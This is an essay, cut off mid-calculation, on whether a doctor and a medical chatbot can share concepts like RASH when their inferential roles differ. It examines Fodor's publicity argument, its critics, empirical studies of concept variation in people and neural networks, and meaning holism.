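# Shared Concepts Between Humans and AI Systems When Their Inferential Roles Differ

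## What it means for two minds to share a concept

Philosophers of mind use "concept" for the reusable parts of thoughts. Someone who thinks that her skin is red combines a concept of skin with a concept of red, and can use either in other thoughts. People seem to share most of their everyday concepts, since they mostly understand each other when they talk about things like skin and colours. Whether a person and a computer program can share a concept is harder to settle, because a program can use a word fluently while the steps that lead to and from it differ from a person's.

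The philosopher Patrick Butlin has used the case of a doctor and a medical chatbot to ask whether machines can have human concepts. The doctor and the chatbot both use the word "rash". The doctor has seen thousands of rashes, touched many of them and had a few herself. The chatbot only takes in and produces text, so all its information about rashes comes from what people have written. The table compares five of the doctor's inferences with five of the chatbot's.

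| | Doctor | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a rash | Sees and feels raised red patches on an arm, and concludes that the patient has a rash | Receives the words "I have a rash", and records that the user has a rash |
| Itching | Concludes that the patient wants to scratch, and remembers what that is like | Moves from the record of a rash to a question about itching |
| Shingles | Infers shingles from a painful, blistering band on one side of the chest | Infers shingles from a typed description of the same band |
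| The glass test | Presses a glass on a feverish patient's spots, sees that they do not fade, and sends the patient to hospital | Receives a report that the spots do not fade under a glass, and tells the user to call an ambulance |
| New medicine | Suspects the handful of drugs that have given her own patients rashes | Ranks hundreds of drugs by how often the medical literature links them with rashes |

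The two agree on shingles and on the glass test, though they start from different evidence. The chatbot has more to go on than the doctor when it comes to new medicines, but it has nothing to match what she gets from looking, touching and having itched. Unlike this chatbot, many current systems also take images. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a case in which a model's internal states show that it has recognised a picture of a face. A camera would give the chatbot a substitute for the doctor's eyes, but not for her experience of itching.

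### The terms, and Frege's puzzle

A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and that a person or machine uses in its processing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the vehicle of a representation, which is the state itself, from what it represents. The doctor's vehicle is presumably some pattern of activity in her brain, and the chatbot's is a pattern of numbers. This difference alone doesn't settle whether they share a concept, since "rash" in ink and "rash" in Braille are also different vehicles but mean the same thing.

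A *concept* is a representation that a thinker can reuse and combine with others to form thoughts. Capitals mark a concept where it could be confused with a word or a thing, so RASH is the concept, "rash" is the English word, and a rash is something on the skin. The *content* of a concept is what it contributes to the truth or accuracy of the thoughts it occurs in. Because of the content of RASH, the doctor's thought that her patient has a rash is true if there is a rash and false if the mark is a bruise. Theories differ on what determines content. The least disputed part of content is *referential content*, which is the thing, kind or property that a concept is about, however the thinker thinks of it.

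In 1892, the German logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic reason for thinking that a name contributes more to a thought than its reference. People once took the bright "star" before sunrise and the bright "star" after sunset for two heavenly bodies, but both are the planet Venus. Nobody learns anything from "the morning star is the morning star", while "the morning star is the evening star" was a discovery, and someone who denied it would be ignorant of astronomy but not irrational. If a name contributed only its reference, people would learn the same thing from both sentences, since both are about the same planet. Frege's answer was that each name goes with its own way of thinking of the planet, which philosophers call a *mode of presentation*.

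Two concepts of a rash can also have the same reference but different modes of presentation. Suppose a clinic files rashes under code 17. A clerk might type 17 all day, and in that sense have rashes in mind, without realising that the spots on her son's arm belong under code 17. In the same way, the doctor may think of rashes as things with a certain look and feel, while the chatbot's concept may present them as whatever people report with the word "rash".

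A *conception* is the body of beliefs, remembered examples and expectations that a thinker associates with a concept. Conceptions change easily. A doctor who reads that a new drug causes rashes now has a slightly different conception, but it is natural to say that she has learned something about rashes using a concept she already had. An *inferential role* is the pattern of inferences that a thinker is disposed to make to and from thoughts containing the concept. The table shows a small part of two such patterns. An inferential role does not include every cause or effect of a thought. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, the philosopher Ned Block gives the example of a depressing thought that lowers someone's immunity, an effect that has nothing to do with what the thought means.

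So the doctor and the chatbot differ in conception and inferential role, and perhaps in mode of presentation. The theories disagree about whether any of these differences amounts to a difference in content.

### What a representation is in a neural network

Chatbots run on neural networks. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a simple one, an imaginary credit-scoring program with ten layers of 128 units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, weights them, applies a mathematical function and passes the result on. Training makes many small changes to the weights to bring the final output closer to the scores human assessors gave. A rejected applicant points to a number in the middle of the network, 13,483, and asks what it means, but the bank cannot say. Early research on image networks suggested that a single unit might stand for something simple, such as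 red or a vertical edge. In larger networks one unit usually responds to many unrelated things, apparently because the network represents more things than it has units. Researchers therefore look at the whole *activation pattern*, the list of numbers that the units produce at one stage, and treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A *learned feature* is a direction in this space that the network has come to use during training. When a network represents both a rash and a fever, its activation pattern might be close to *a* · **r** + *b* · **f**, where **r** and **f** are the directions for rash and fever and *a* and *b* measure how strongly each is present. A space with many dimensions can hold a great number of directions that are almost at right angles, so the features interfere with each other only a little. "Feature" is also used for the property in the world that the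 direction stands for. Williams and colleagues warn against confusing the two, since the direction is a vehicle of representation and the property is its content.

### Why a shared word is not enough

Even among people, using the same word does not always mean having the same concept. An American and an Englishman both say "chips" but have different foods in mind. People can also share a concept without having a word in common, as a French doctor and an English doctor can with RASH. They usually resolve such mismatches by asking for a definition.

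*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why the remedy works for people and may fail for machines. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant string of text, whether a definition or an example, as a valid use of the concept (1) or an invalid one (0). One such function, *f\**, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. There are therefore small sets of questions, called keystones, such that any *human* interpretation that matches *f\** on the keystone matches it everywhere. A correct definition often serves as a keystone. But if a machine can go wrong in ways that no person would, a good definition no longer shows that it grasps the concept.

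The seven models in the study went wrong in this way. They defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of their definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example of it, and their scores for sorting examples from non-examples were only about halfway between chance and perfect. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. These models are now old, and the percentages can't be used to judge current ones, but a newer paper, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), reports something similar. The models it tested could tell when a technical term was used in the wrong context, but they rejected correct definitions.

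Failures of this kind are failures of use, while a second sort of evidence concerns what comes to mind. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models a task that psychologists had given to people, which was to list the properties, situations or associations that a word suggests. The words were 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into types, such as bodily experience, emotion and word association, and compared the resulting profiles. The best model's profile correlated with the human one at 0.37, whereas they estimate that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models offered more word associations than people do and fewer feelings. But when the researchers asked directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, colour, touch and so on, the best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89. The information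 is largely there, but the models do not bring it up unprompted as people do. This result shows that people and models differ in conception, or in how readily they draw on it, but it does not by itself establish a difference in content. A model whose associations with "justice" are bookish may still be representing justice. A test of abstract nouns also reveals little about RASH.

### Three questions about the machine

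Discussions of machines and concepts tend to conflate three questions. One is whether the machine represents anything at all, which *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes from the question of what it represents. Engineers often call any activation pattern in the middle of a network a representation. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the philosophical sense is stricter. A state that varies with some feature of the world represents that feature only if the system also uses the state in the right way.

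Some of the best evidence that language models use their internal patterns comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves and found internal patterns that matched the position on the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when they changed the pattern for one disc from black to white, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. The pattern was therefore guiding the model's output. Othello is an easy case, though, because the list of moves fully determines the position, whereas nothing a user types fully determines the state of her skin. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that fluency cannot show whether a model's states have content, because states tuned to the statistics of text might produce fluent language without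 it.

Even if the machine represents things, it may not do so with concepts. In 1982, the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a test called the *generality constraint*: a thinker who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. If the chatbot can represent that the rash is new and that the scar is itchy, it must also be able to represent that the rash is itchy and that the scar is new. A system would fail if it had one state for new rashes and another for itchy scars, and neither state had separable parts, even if each was about something. Elisabeth Camp has noted that a system can pass weakly or strongly. It passes weakly if it forms the new combination only when the input supplies it, and strongly if it can form the combination unprompted and use it, as a chatbot would if it generated the hypothesis that a rash was shingles and picked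 its next question to find out.

The evidence on whether neural networks can recombine concepts is mixed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave a model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The part of the process that finds a capital evidently worked with a different state, as recombination requires. They add that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. However, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) re-examines Lake and Baroni's 2023 network and finds that it fails their own tests of systematic behaviour after small changes to the rules. That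 network is not a chatbot, so the result does not directly apply to chatbots.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that language models have concepts in the human sense, arguing that theirs are statistical clusters of words with no experience or education behind them. But this objection concerns where the clusters came from, and Evans's test depends only on whether a thinker can recombine what it has.

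The remaining question, which is the problem of shared concepts, is whether the machine's concepts have the same content as ours, so that the chatbot's RASH and the doctor's contribute in the same way to whether a thought is true. We can assume favourable answers to the other two questions wherever an argument needs them. Butlin answers by appealing to what a chatbot is for and to the language it shares with us. Another approach starts from inferential role. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes, an account of meaning in terms of the mind's internal workings could apply to language models too, and a system can have an inferential role without ever having touched a rash.

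Whether the doctor and the chatbot share RASH then depends on which inferences, if any, fix a concept's content. According to *holism*, all of a concept's inferential connections do, so every row of the table matters. According to *molecularism*, only a small privileged set does, so "chase" might just mean *try to catch*, and the doctor and the chatbot share RASH if they share the privileged set for RASH. According to *atomism*, no inference fixes content, and the content of RASH depends on the concept's link to rashes. Jerry Fodor, the best-known atomist, thought that any acceptable theory must allow many different thinkers to have the same concepts.

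## Fodor's argument that concepts must be public

In *Concepts*, Fodor (1998) sets five conditions that any theory of concepts has to meet. Four of them are that concepts can act as causes in the mind, that they apply to things in the world, that they combine into thoughts, and that people learn quite a lot of them. The fifth is that concepts are public, or in his words, "the sorts of things that lots of people can, and do, share". Because of the "do", a theory on which two people could share a concept but practically never did would fail this condition.

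For Fodor, a concept is a symbol in the mind, and people share concepts much as they share words. If "rash" appears twice on a page, there are two tokens (the marks in ink) of one type (the word). The doctor's RASH and her colleague's RASH are tokens in two heads, and the doctors share the concept if both tokens belong to the same type. To meet the publicity condition, a theory must not sort tokens so strictly that nearly every token has its own type.

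Fodor expects to share the concept FOOD with Aristotle, who lived in a very different culture, TRIANGLE with Einstein, HOUSE with a four-year-old, and TREE with Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy. Keller is the closest of these to the chatbot because she had to learn a great deal through language, but she could touch a tree. If a theory or experiment implies that Fodor's concept DOG differs from Aristotle's, he takes that as a strong reason to doubt it.

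### The argument in steps

1. Psychological generalisations and communication require that different people often have the same concepts.
2. If inferential role individuates concepts, two people have the same concept only if their concepts have the same role.
3. No two people have concepts with the same total role.
4. There is no principled way to pick out a subset of inferences that matters while the rest do not.
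5. So inferential role does not individuate concepts.

To *individuate* concepts is to settle when we have one concept and when we have two. Suppose that one doctor suspects penicillin whenever she sees a rash and her colleague does not. Their concepts of a rash then differ in total role, so if total role individuates concepts, the two doctors do not share RASH. The natural reply is that the inference to penicillin is medical knowledge and not part of what makes a concept RASH, but anyone who says this has to explain which inferences are part of it, and according to step 4, no one can. The same problem arises for any two people and almost any concept, so almost no one would share concepts with anyone else, which contradicts step 1.

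Holists defend step 3, and molecularists reject step 4. Fodor accepts the whole argument and looks for content in the links between concepts and the world. Steps 1 and 2 also have difficulties.

### Does a different role make a different concept?

Step 2 follows almost directly from the meaning of "individuate", so the interesting question is why anyone would think inferential role individuates concepts. The idea works well for logical concepts. Having the concept IF is plausibly just being disposed to reason in certain ways, such as inferring that the match is off from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining". Fodor thinks philosophers then extended this account from IF and SOME to TABLE and TREE without much argument. He finds a similar leap in early artificial intelligence, where researchers reasoned that if a computer could think by drawing inferences, it could also mean things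 by drawing inferences.

Defenders of the idea often compare concepts to chess pieces. What makes a piece a rook is how it moves and what it can do to the other pieces, and what makes a concept DOG is supposedly its relations to ANIMAL and other concepts. Fodor replies that a queen in chess doesn't mean anything, whereas "dog" means *dog*, which is why we can translate "dog" into French but can't translate a queen. The reply weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that inferences play no part in fixing what "dog" means.

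A more serious worry is how strictly to read "the same role". In a review of Fodor's book, Stainton and Viger (2000) imagine Juan, a fiercely patriotic Uruguayan who thinks in both Spanish and English. He is slightly more inclined to conclude that Latin philosophers were gifted when he thinks of Cicero by his Spanish name, "Cicerón", than when he thinks of him as "Cicero". The two ways of thinking differ slightly in their effects, yet it would be odd to say that the two names differ in meaning for him. Frege attributed such differences to the "colouring" of words, which he distinguished from their sense.

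If Juan's patriotism does not turn one concept into two, then not every difference in the effects of a thought counts as a difference in role. An inferentialist can accept this and still hold step 2. But she then needs a rule for which differences count, and that rule is hard to distinguish from the one that, according to step 4, nobody has. Step 2 is therefore safe mainly because the argument depends mostly on step 4. Step 2 is also safe for theories that add something to inferential role, such as a view on which a concept's meaning is its role together with its reference. Two concepts that differ in role still differ in meaning on such a view, even if both are about rashes.

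### Thirsty people

Fodor's main support for step 1 comes from psychology. We explain what people do by their beliefs and desires. For example, Mary walks to the kitchen because she wants water and believes there is some in the tap. This explanation is good partly because it fits a generalisation that covers other people too: thirsty people who believe there is water in front of them drink, other things being equal. Mary and her brother both fall under this generalisation only if each has a belief that contains the concept WATER.

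Fodor argues that if everyone else's concept WATER were different from his, he would be the only person who had ever wanted a drink of water, and the generalisation would apply only to him. Nobody else could state it, because "water" would mean something different when they used the word. The problem would be worse if, as he thinks likely, anyone who denies that people share concepts must also deny that one person keeps the same concepts over time, since the generalisation might then not apply to Fodor the next day.

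How much this matters depends on how much of everyday psychology one wants to keep, and Fodor wanted to keep nearly all of it. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote his remark that its collapse would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". They report that, by his standard, saving it would require a respectable science to recognise states that can be true or false, that cause behaviour, and that largely obey the generalisations of common sense. A philosopher who expects the science of the mind to do without beliefs and desires can reject this support for step 1, though most people would be unwilling to give up that much.

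A less drastic objection is that the generalisation about thirst may not need shared *concepts*. If Mary and her brother both have some concept that refers to water, both will drink, however differently they think of it. John Beverley has formalised Fodor's argument from psychological laws to publicity, and he judges it unsound given Fodor's own account of content and treatment of Frege's puzzle. Beverley suggests that Fodor would do better to argue that publicity is the best explanation of what psychology finds, but he expects that to be difficult.

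### Real disagreements

Fodor also supports step 1 by pointing out that people agree and disagree with each other. He remarks that two people can argue about whether Richard Nixon was merely crooked or very crooked only if they both have the concept of being crooked. Similarly, if one doctor says that a patient has a rash and another denies it, we assume that one of them is wrong. But if each doctor had her own concept of a rash, both might be right in their own senses, and they would have nothing to argue about.

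People sometimes talk past each other in this way, as the American and the Englishman might over chips. Misenheimer, in *The Publicity of Concepts*, argues that we can tell these cases from real disagreements only if people often share the same thoughts. If they almost never did, nearly every dispute would be merely apparent and the distinction would be useless. Misenheimer also thinks Fodor's own theory fails the test because it makes concepts depend on too many details of the individual. He prefers to tie concepts closely to the words of a public language.

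The argument gives good reason to think that people who disagree must have something in common, but it is less clear what they must share. Suppose that someone in the ancient world says that the morning star is a planet, while her neighbour says that the evening star is not. They cannot both be right, since they are talking about the same object, yet neither will notice the conflict. So having the same reference may be enough for two claims to conflict, but the speakers need more than that to *recognise* the conflict. A further question, about communication, is whether they need identical concepts or only enough background to work out what the other is talking about.

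### Weaker kinds of publicity

Lalumera (2005) argues in *Are Concepts Public?* that Fodor's publicity requirement conflates three things people might share. She uses "cognitive content" for whatever distinguishes two concepts of the same thing, without specifying what that is. The table lists her three kinds of publicity, with rashes as the example.

| Kind of publicity | What two people have in common | Example |
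|---|---|---|
| Strong identity | The same reference and the same cognitive content | Two doctors who think of rashes in exactly the same way |
| Similarity | The same reference and overlapping cognitive content | Two doctors who trained in different countries |
| Functional identity | The same reference only | A doctor, and a clerk who knows rashes only as code 17 |

She says Fodor's argument works against his rivals only if publicity means strong identity. Most psychologists think of a concept as a structured ability to sort things, which draws on remembered examples, typical features or beliefs. No two people have exactly the same store of these, but two people may well have similar stores, and they can certainly have concepts of the same things.

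Andy Clark and Jesse Prinz, whom Lalumera quotes, think that similar concepts are enough to explain why people point at the same animal when they say "mule", and why they go to a chiropractor when their backs hurt. The concepts don't have to be identical, and we can measure their similarity by counting the features that two people use to represent a mule.

Fodor replies that explaining similarity between concepts requires some contents to be identical. Suppose you and I have similar concepts of George Washington because we share most of our beliefs about him. If we literally share those beliefs, some contents are identical. If the beliefs are only similar, we still do not know what similarity is. He thinks counting features does not help, because if your CAT and mine are similar because "has a tail" is on both lists, it must be the same feature on both.

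Lalumera answers that similarity between concepts does not have to depend on beliefs. Two people's concepts of a dog might overlap because both draw on the same kinds of percept and remembered image, and a person can have a percept without having a concept of it. I think this is a fair answer to the charge that similar concepts presuppose identical concepts, although both people's senses must still respond in the same way. That is a modest assumption for humans, whose eyes and ears are alike enough, but a much larger one for a chatbot that only receives text. This defence therefore works better for two doctors than for the doctor and her machine.

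Lalumera also argues that similarity between people's concepts is a result of communication rather than a precondition for it. Communication can begin as long as two people have concepts of the same thing. You and I may associate different images with the Eiffel Tower, but we can both keep track of it and talk about it. As we talk, we exchange information, and our concepts grow more alike. This is especially clear for concepts such as MORTGAGE and ELECTION, which people can only acquire through language. She still thinks psychological generalisations need similar concepts, and she admits that her account assumes concepts can change with experience, which a strong nativist would dispute.

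If Lalumera is right, step 1 is true only on a weak reading, and the argument's conclusion no longer follows. People could share reference while their inferential roles, and so their concepts in the fine-grained sense, still differed. But an inferentialist can give this reply only if something other than the whole inferential role fixes reference. If every inference helped determine what RASH refers to, two people with different roles might not even be thinking about the same thing.

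### Can people share Fodor's own concepts?

Aydede (1998), in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, turns the publicity requirement on its author. Fodor holds that the content of a concept is simply its reference. That leaves Frege's puzzle, since a thinker can have two concepts of Venus without realising that they are about one planet. Fodor's solution is that the two concepts involve different mental symbols. A concept is therefore a pair, consisting of what the symbol refers to and the type of symbol that does the referring. Aydede writes the concept DOG as

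DOG = ⟨dog, #dog#⟩

where #dog# is the symbol in the thinker's head. Two people share DOG only if they match in both places. The reference is easy enough, but it is hard to see what would make a symbol in one head the same type as a symbol in another.

Aydede considers three ways to sort the symbols. We cannot sort them by what they mean, because the second place is meant to distinguish symbols that mean the same thing. We cannot sort them by their physical form either, because there is no reason to expect everyone's #dog# to be the same pattern in the brain, and Fodor agrees that it probably is not. The third way is to sort them by what they do, for example by the fact that #dog# tends to lead to #animal#, but that is an inferential role. So if people's inferential roles differ too much for them to share concepts on the inferentialist's theory, they also differ too much on Fodor's.

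Aydede objects to the idea that we could recognise #dog# by its spelling in something like a mental alphabet, on the grounds that nobody knows what spelling would be in a brain, apart from physical form or causal role. In *Concepts: Where Subjectivism Goes Wrong*, Hans-Johann Glock defends an older version of this objection, Frege's argument that if concepts were in the head, different people could not share them. Fodor thought that he had answered Frege by distinguishing types from tokens, but Glock argues that the objection survives this distinction.

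The best reply on Fodor's behalf is that people need to share only the first member of the pair, *content*, which is reference. Psychological laws are stated only in terms of content. Aydede suspects that this is what Fodor meant, since Fodor often writes "concept" where "content" would fit better. The case of the thirsty people then poses no problem, because they all have some symbol that refers to water.

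Aydede objects first that the reply means accepting that people do not strictly share concepts, which is what Fodor held against everyone else. His second objection is that it leaves out generalisations that people use all the time. In the stories, Superman and Clark Kent are the same man, but frightened people run towards Superman and not towards Clark Kent. "People feel safer when they believe that Superman is nearby" is true, but it becomes false if "Clark Kent" replaces "Superman". A psychology that mentions only reference cannot distinguish the two sentences. Fodor counts such cases as exceptions to the laws. For example, when Oedipus marries his mother without knowing who she is, he is an exception to the law that people act to get what they want. Aydede finds this unsatisfying because ordinary people can easily explain what Oedipus did, and can do the same for a whole crowd running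 towards Superman.

Neither answer is fatal, since laws that cover most cases are still useful. But the reply leaves Fodor with a bigger problem than a few exceptions. If publicity means only that people share reference, it is the weakest kind Lalumera describes, and she points out that almost any theory of concepts can provide it. If Fodor reads his requirement weakly enough to meet it himself, he has trouble using it to rule out his rivals.

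### Do people in fact share concepts?

Fodor finds it obvious that people share concepts such as DOG and TREE. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested a related assumption in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each person one target, either an animal, such as a finch, or an American politician. Each person answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", covering every pair of the nine other animals or politicians on the list. The researchers asked each question twice to see how consistent people were. They also asked people to guess how many others out of a hundred would give the same answer.

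People agreed with themselves 88 per cent of the time and with each other only about 50 per cent of the time. So the differences between people were not just careless clicking. The researchers then sorted the people who had the same target into groups with similar answers, and treated each group as having its own variant of the concept. More groups will always fit the answers better, so the method starts with a preference for few. Before looking at any answers, it gives a division of *n* people into groups of sizes *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ the probability

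(*x*₁ − 1)! × … × (*x*ₖ − 1)! / *n*!

With four people, the chance that they all belong together starts at 3!/4!, or one in four, while the chance that they are all separate starts at one in 24. Their answers have to differ enough to overcome this initial advantage.

They were. The method found between 5 and 13 variants for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. To estimate how many more there might be outside the sample, the researchers applied a formula that ecologists use to count species. Its basic form adds *f*₁²/2*f*₂ to the number of groups observed, where *f*₁ is the number of groups with one member and *f*₂ the number with two. If many variants turned up only once, others probably did not turn up at all. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. The chance that two random people share a variant was between 14 and 70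 per cent for the animals and 13 and 33 per cent for the politicians.

A further experiment used a different method and found similar numbers of variants, 6 to 11 for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about the features of each. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, for example, but there was no such agreement about whether they are graceful.

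People also had little idea how much they differed. They guessed that about two-thirds of others would give the same answer as they did, whether almost nobody or a large majority actually agreed with them. Their guesses rose only for questions on which agreement was very high.

Fodor would not be troubled by the variants, because he said in advance that he would distrust any experiment that split ordinary concepts this way. He has a point about what the experiment measures. Two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful still seem to be disagreeing about seals. The questions bring out what people believe about an animal and which comparisons strike them, and these belong to a person's conception. Different answers would reveal differences in content only if conceptions fix content, which is what is in dispute. The researchers themselves note that people may have understood words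 like "interesting" differently, which would affect their answers about a politician even if they thought of him the same way.

The guesses about agreement are more awkward for Fodor. Part of his evidence that people share concepts is that they plainly seem to, but the study shows that people can feel sure of agreement that does not exist. It is still very plausible that the participants shared reference, with almost all of them thinking about finches when they read "finch". But the feeling of being understood is poor evidence that people share more than reference.

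### What the argument yields for machines

If Fodor's argument is sound, the doctor and the chatbot do not need identical inferential roles to share RASH. Differences in how they find rashes or come to suspect medicines would not settle whether they share the concept, just as such differences do not settle it for two doctors. Differing inferential roles would therefore not be a conclusive reason to deny that a chatbot can have human concepts. Even if step 4 fails and some privileged inferences do matter, the two would have to agree only on those.

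But removing an obstacle does not show that any machine shares a concept with anyone. Step 1 is about people, and we accept it because we already explain human behaviour by beliefs and desires, and those explanations work. They would still work if the laws of psychology did not cover chatbots, just as thirst explains why people drink water even though chatbots are never thirsty.

One might make a similar case for machines. The doctor and the chatbot both treat spots that do not fade under a glass as an emergency, and one generalisation might cover both: anyone who believes that a patient has such a rash, and wants the patient to live, will send for help. If many generalisations like this predicted what chatbots do in new situations, and did so better than an explanation that left beliefs out, that would be a reason to think that chatbots share some of our concepts. Fodor assumes that such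 generalisations work for people, but we would have to find out whether they work for chatbots. Apparent disagreement between a person and a machine is even weaker evidence of shared concepts. If a nurse thinks that a patient has a fever and the thermometer reads 37 degrees, one of them is wrong, but the thermometer does not have the concept FEVER.

Machines also create a problem for step 3. No two people have the same total inferential role, but two copies of one chatbot with the same settings do, at least until they receive different inputs. Their internal symbols also match, so Aydede's difficulty about comparing symbols across heads does not arise between them. A holist could therefore say that the copies share every concept with each other and none with the doctor. The difficulty is greatest between the chatbot and the doctor, because a computer and a brain have no common physical form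 that we could use to match their symbols. On Fodor's theory, the most we could easily hope for is that the chatbot and the doctor share referential content.

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) made the one direct attempt to turn Fodor's conditions into tests for neural networks. They showed networks artificial pictures of shapes belonging to 18 invented classes, with names like "dax" and "blick". Each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of edge. Every dax, for example, consisted of ovals in a horizontal row with clean edges. The first test was whether a network applied the right names to new pictures, and the second was whether it represented a component such as *horizontal* in the same way in every class. The other two tests involved deleting a component from the network's internal state to see whether the other components survived and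 whether the network then lost the ability to use the deleted one.

The networks did well on the first three tests. They named about 98 per cent of the pictures correctly, and the researchers could usually detect or delete one component without ruining the others. But all five networks failed the last test. After the researchers deleted the layout, for example, the networks could still tell classes apart by their layout far more often than chance. So the state the researchers found was apparently not the one the networks were using, although Lovering and Pavlick add that their deletion method may have been at fault.

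Lovering and Pavlick hardly tested publicity on its own. They merged it with Fodor's condition that concepts apply to things in the world, and counted a network as meeting both if it gave the names that an idealised human would give. This tests whether a network draws the line between daxes and blicks in the right place but ignores how it does so, which makes it at most a test of shared reference. The idealised human was also not much like real people. When 150 people tried the task, their most common answer was correct only 63 per cent of the time, mainly because they found it hard to tell clean edges from fuzzy ones. The networks matched the researchers' definitions better than people did, so that match is weak evidence that they share a concept with people.

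These old networks worked with pictures of shapes. Later experiments, such as the one in which Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, have had more success with the causal question, but they do not compare a model's features with anything in a person. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes a study that adapted a task Marti and colleagues gave to people, which counts the variants of a concept in a population. The study found that alignment, the further training meant to make a model behave as people want, reduces the diversity of a language model's concepts. Counting variants can show this reduction, but it does not settle whether a model's FINCH has the same content as anyone's.

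## Holism: content fixed by all of a concept's inferences

Few holists start from the idea that every inference matters. They usually reach it by an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) sets out for words, and which works the same way for concepts:

1. Some of a concept's inferential properties belong to its content.
2. If some of them do, all of them do.
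3. So all of them do.

Atomists deny the first premise and molecularists deny the second.

### Why some inferences seem to matter

The case for the first premise rests mostly on how it helps explain behaviour. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares two thoughts he might have while crossing a road: "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". Both are about the same man and the same danger, but the first will make him jump, whereas the second may not if he has come to believe that he is Napoleon. What each thought leads him to infer and do explains this difference, which reference alone can't explain.

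Fodor's answer to such puzzles was that the thinker has two mental symbols for one thing. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, argues that this answer relies on inferential role after all. He starts with Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who grows up in Paris believing that "Londres" is pretty, then moves to an ugly part of London and decides that "London" is not, without realising that they are the same city. Pierre has two names, so we can easily credit him with two symbols. But someone might hear of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman and wrongly take them for two men. He has only one name, yet he reasons as if he had two. Only his reasoning gives us grounds to credit him with two symbols, so Bilgrami concludes that the symbols depend on the inferences and cannot replace them.

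This is a strong argument that psychologists need something finer-grained than reference. It is a weaker argument about content, since Fodor can accept that need and still equate content with reference.

### Why some might mean all

The usual support for the second premise is step 4 of Fodor's argument, that nobody can say where to draw the line between the inferences that matter and those that don't. Molecularists seem to need a distinction between inferences that hold because of meaning and inferences that hold because of facts, and many philosophers doubt that it exists. But Block, though a holist himself, points out that this argument is fallacious. No principle settles how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. Similarly, some inferences can clearly matter and others clearly not, even if there is no sharp line between them.

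Holists therefore need more direct reasons, and one comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. He argued that evidence bears on statements together, not one at a time. Suppose a doctor decides from a rash that a child has measles, and then the blood test comes back negative. She could give up the diagnosis, but she could also conclude that the nurse took the blood too early or that the laboratory mixed up two samples. The result counts against all her assumptions together, and she has to choose which to drop. The logical positivists had earlier held that the meaning of a statement is the way one would verify it. Combining this view with Quine's implies holism. If the meaning of "the child has measles" is whatever would confirm it, and what would confirm it depends on the doctor's other beliefs, then its meaning depends on those beliefs too.

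This argument is somewhat less persuasive now because few philosophers still accept the part it takes from the positivists. Block gives another reason for holism that doesn't rely on that part. Students of physics don't learn FORCE, MASS and KINETIC ENERGY from definitions in terms they already understand, because there are no such definitions. They learn these concepts together, by solving problems. This is good evidence that the concepts of one theory depend on each other, but it doesn't show that they depend on unrelated concepts such as RASH.

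The other main source of holism is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. Believing you will win the lottery differs from wanting to win it because only the belief leads you to test-drive a Ferrari. Many functionalists also explain the content of mental states by what those states do. But a functional theory of the whole mind has to include every difference that could affect what people do. Block imagines that one person in pain says "damn" and another says "darn". Their pains have different effects, so their desires to avoid pain also differ functionally, as do the beliefs that interact with those desires. If mental states are defined by their function, the two people have none in common. Some functionalists hope to describe minds coarsely enough that "damn" and "darn" count as the same response. In the 1990s, Block thought nobody had managed this even for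 pain, and he expected it to be harder for content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds theories on which a word's meaning is its pattern of occurrence in a large body of text, which philosophers usually associate with language models. In its example of how quickly connections spread, "squirrel" is linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", and similar chains join every word to every other. If a word's meaning includes all its links, a change anywhere along a chain changes the meanings of the words at both ends.

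### How unlikely it is to share a concept

The result is instability, meaning that any difference in belief becomes a difference in the content of every concept. A rough calculation shows how severe this is. Suppose that two thinkers each have 1,000 dispositions to make or refuse inferences involving RASH, and that for each one the probability that they agree is 0.99. If the agreements are independent, the probability that they agree on all of them is

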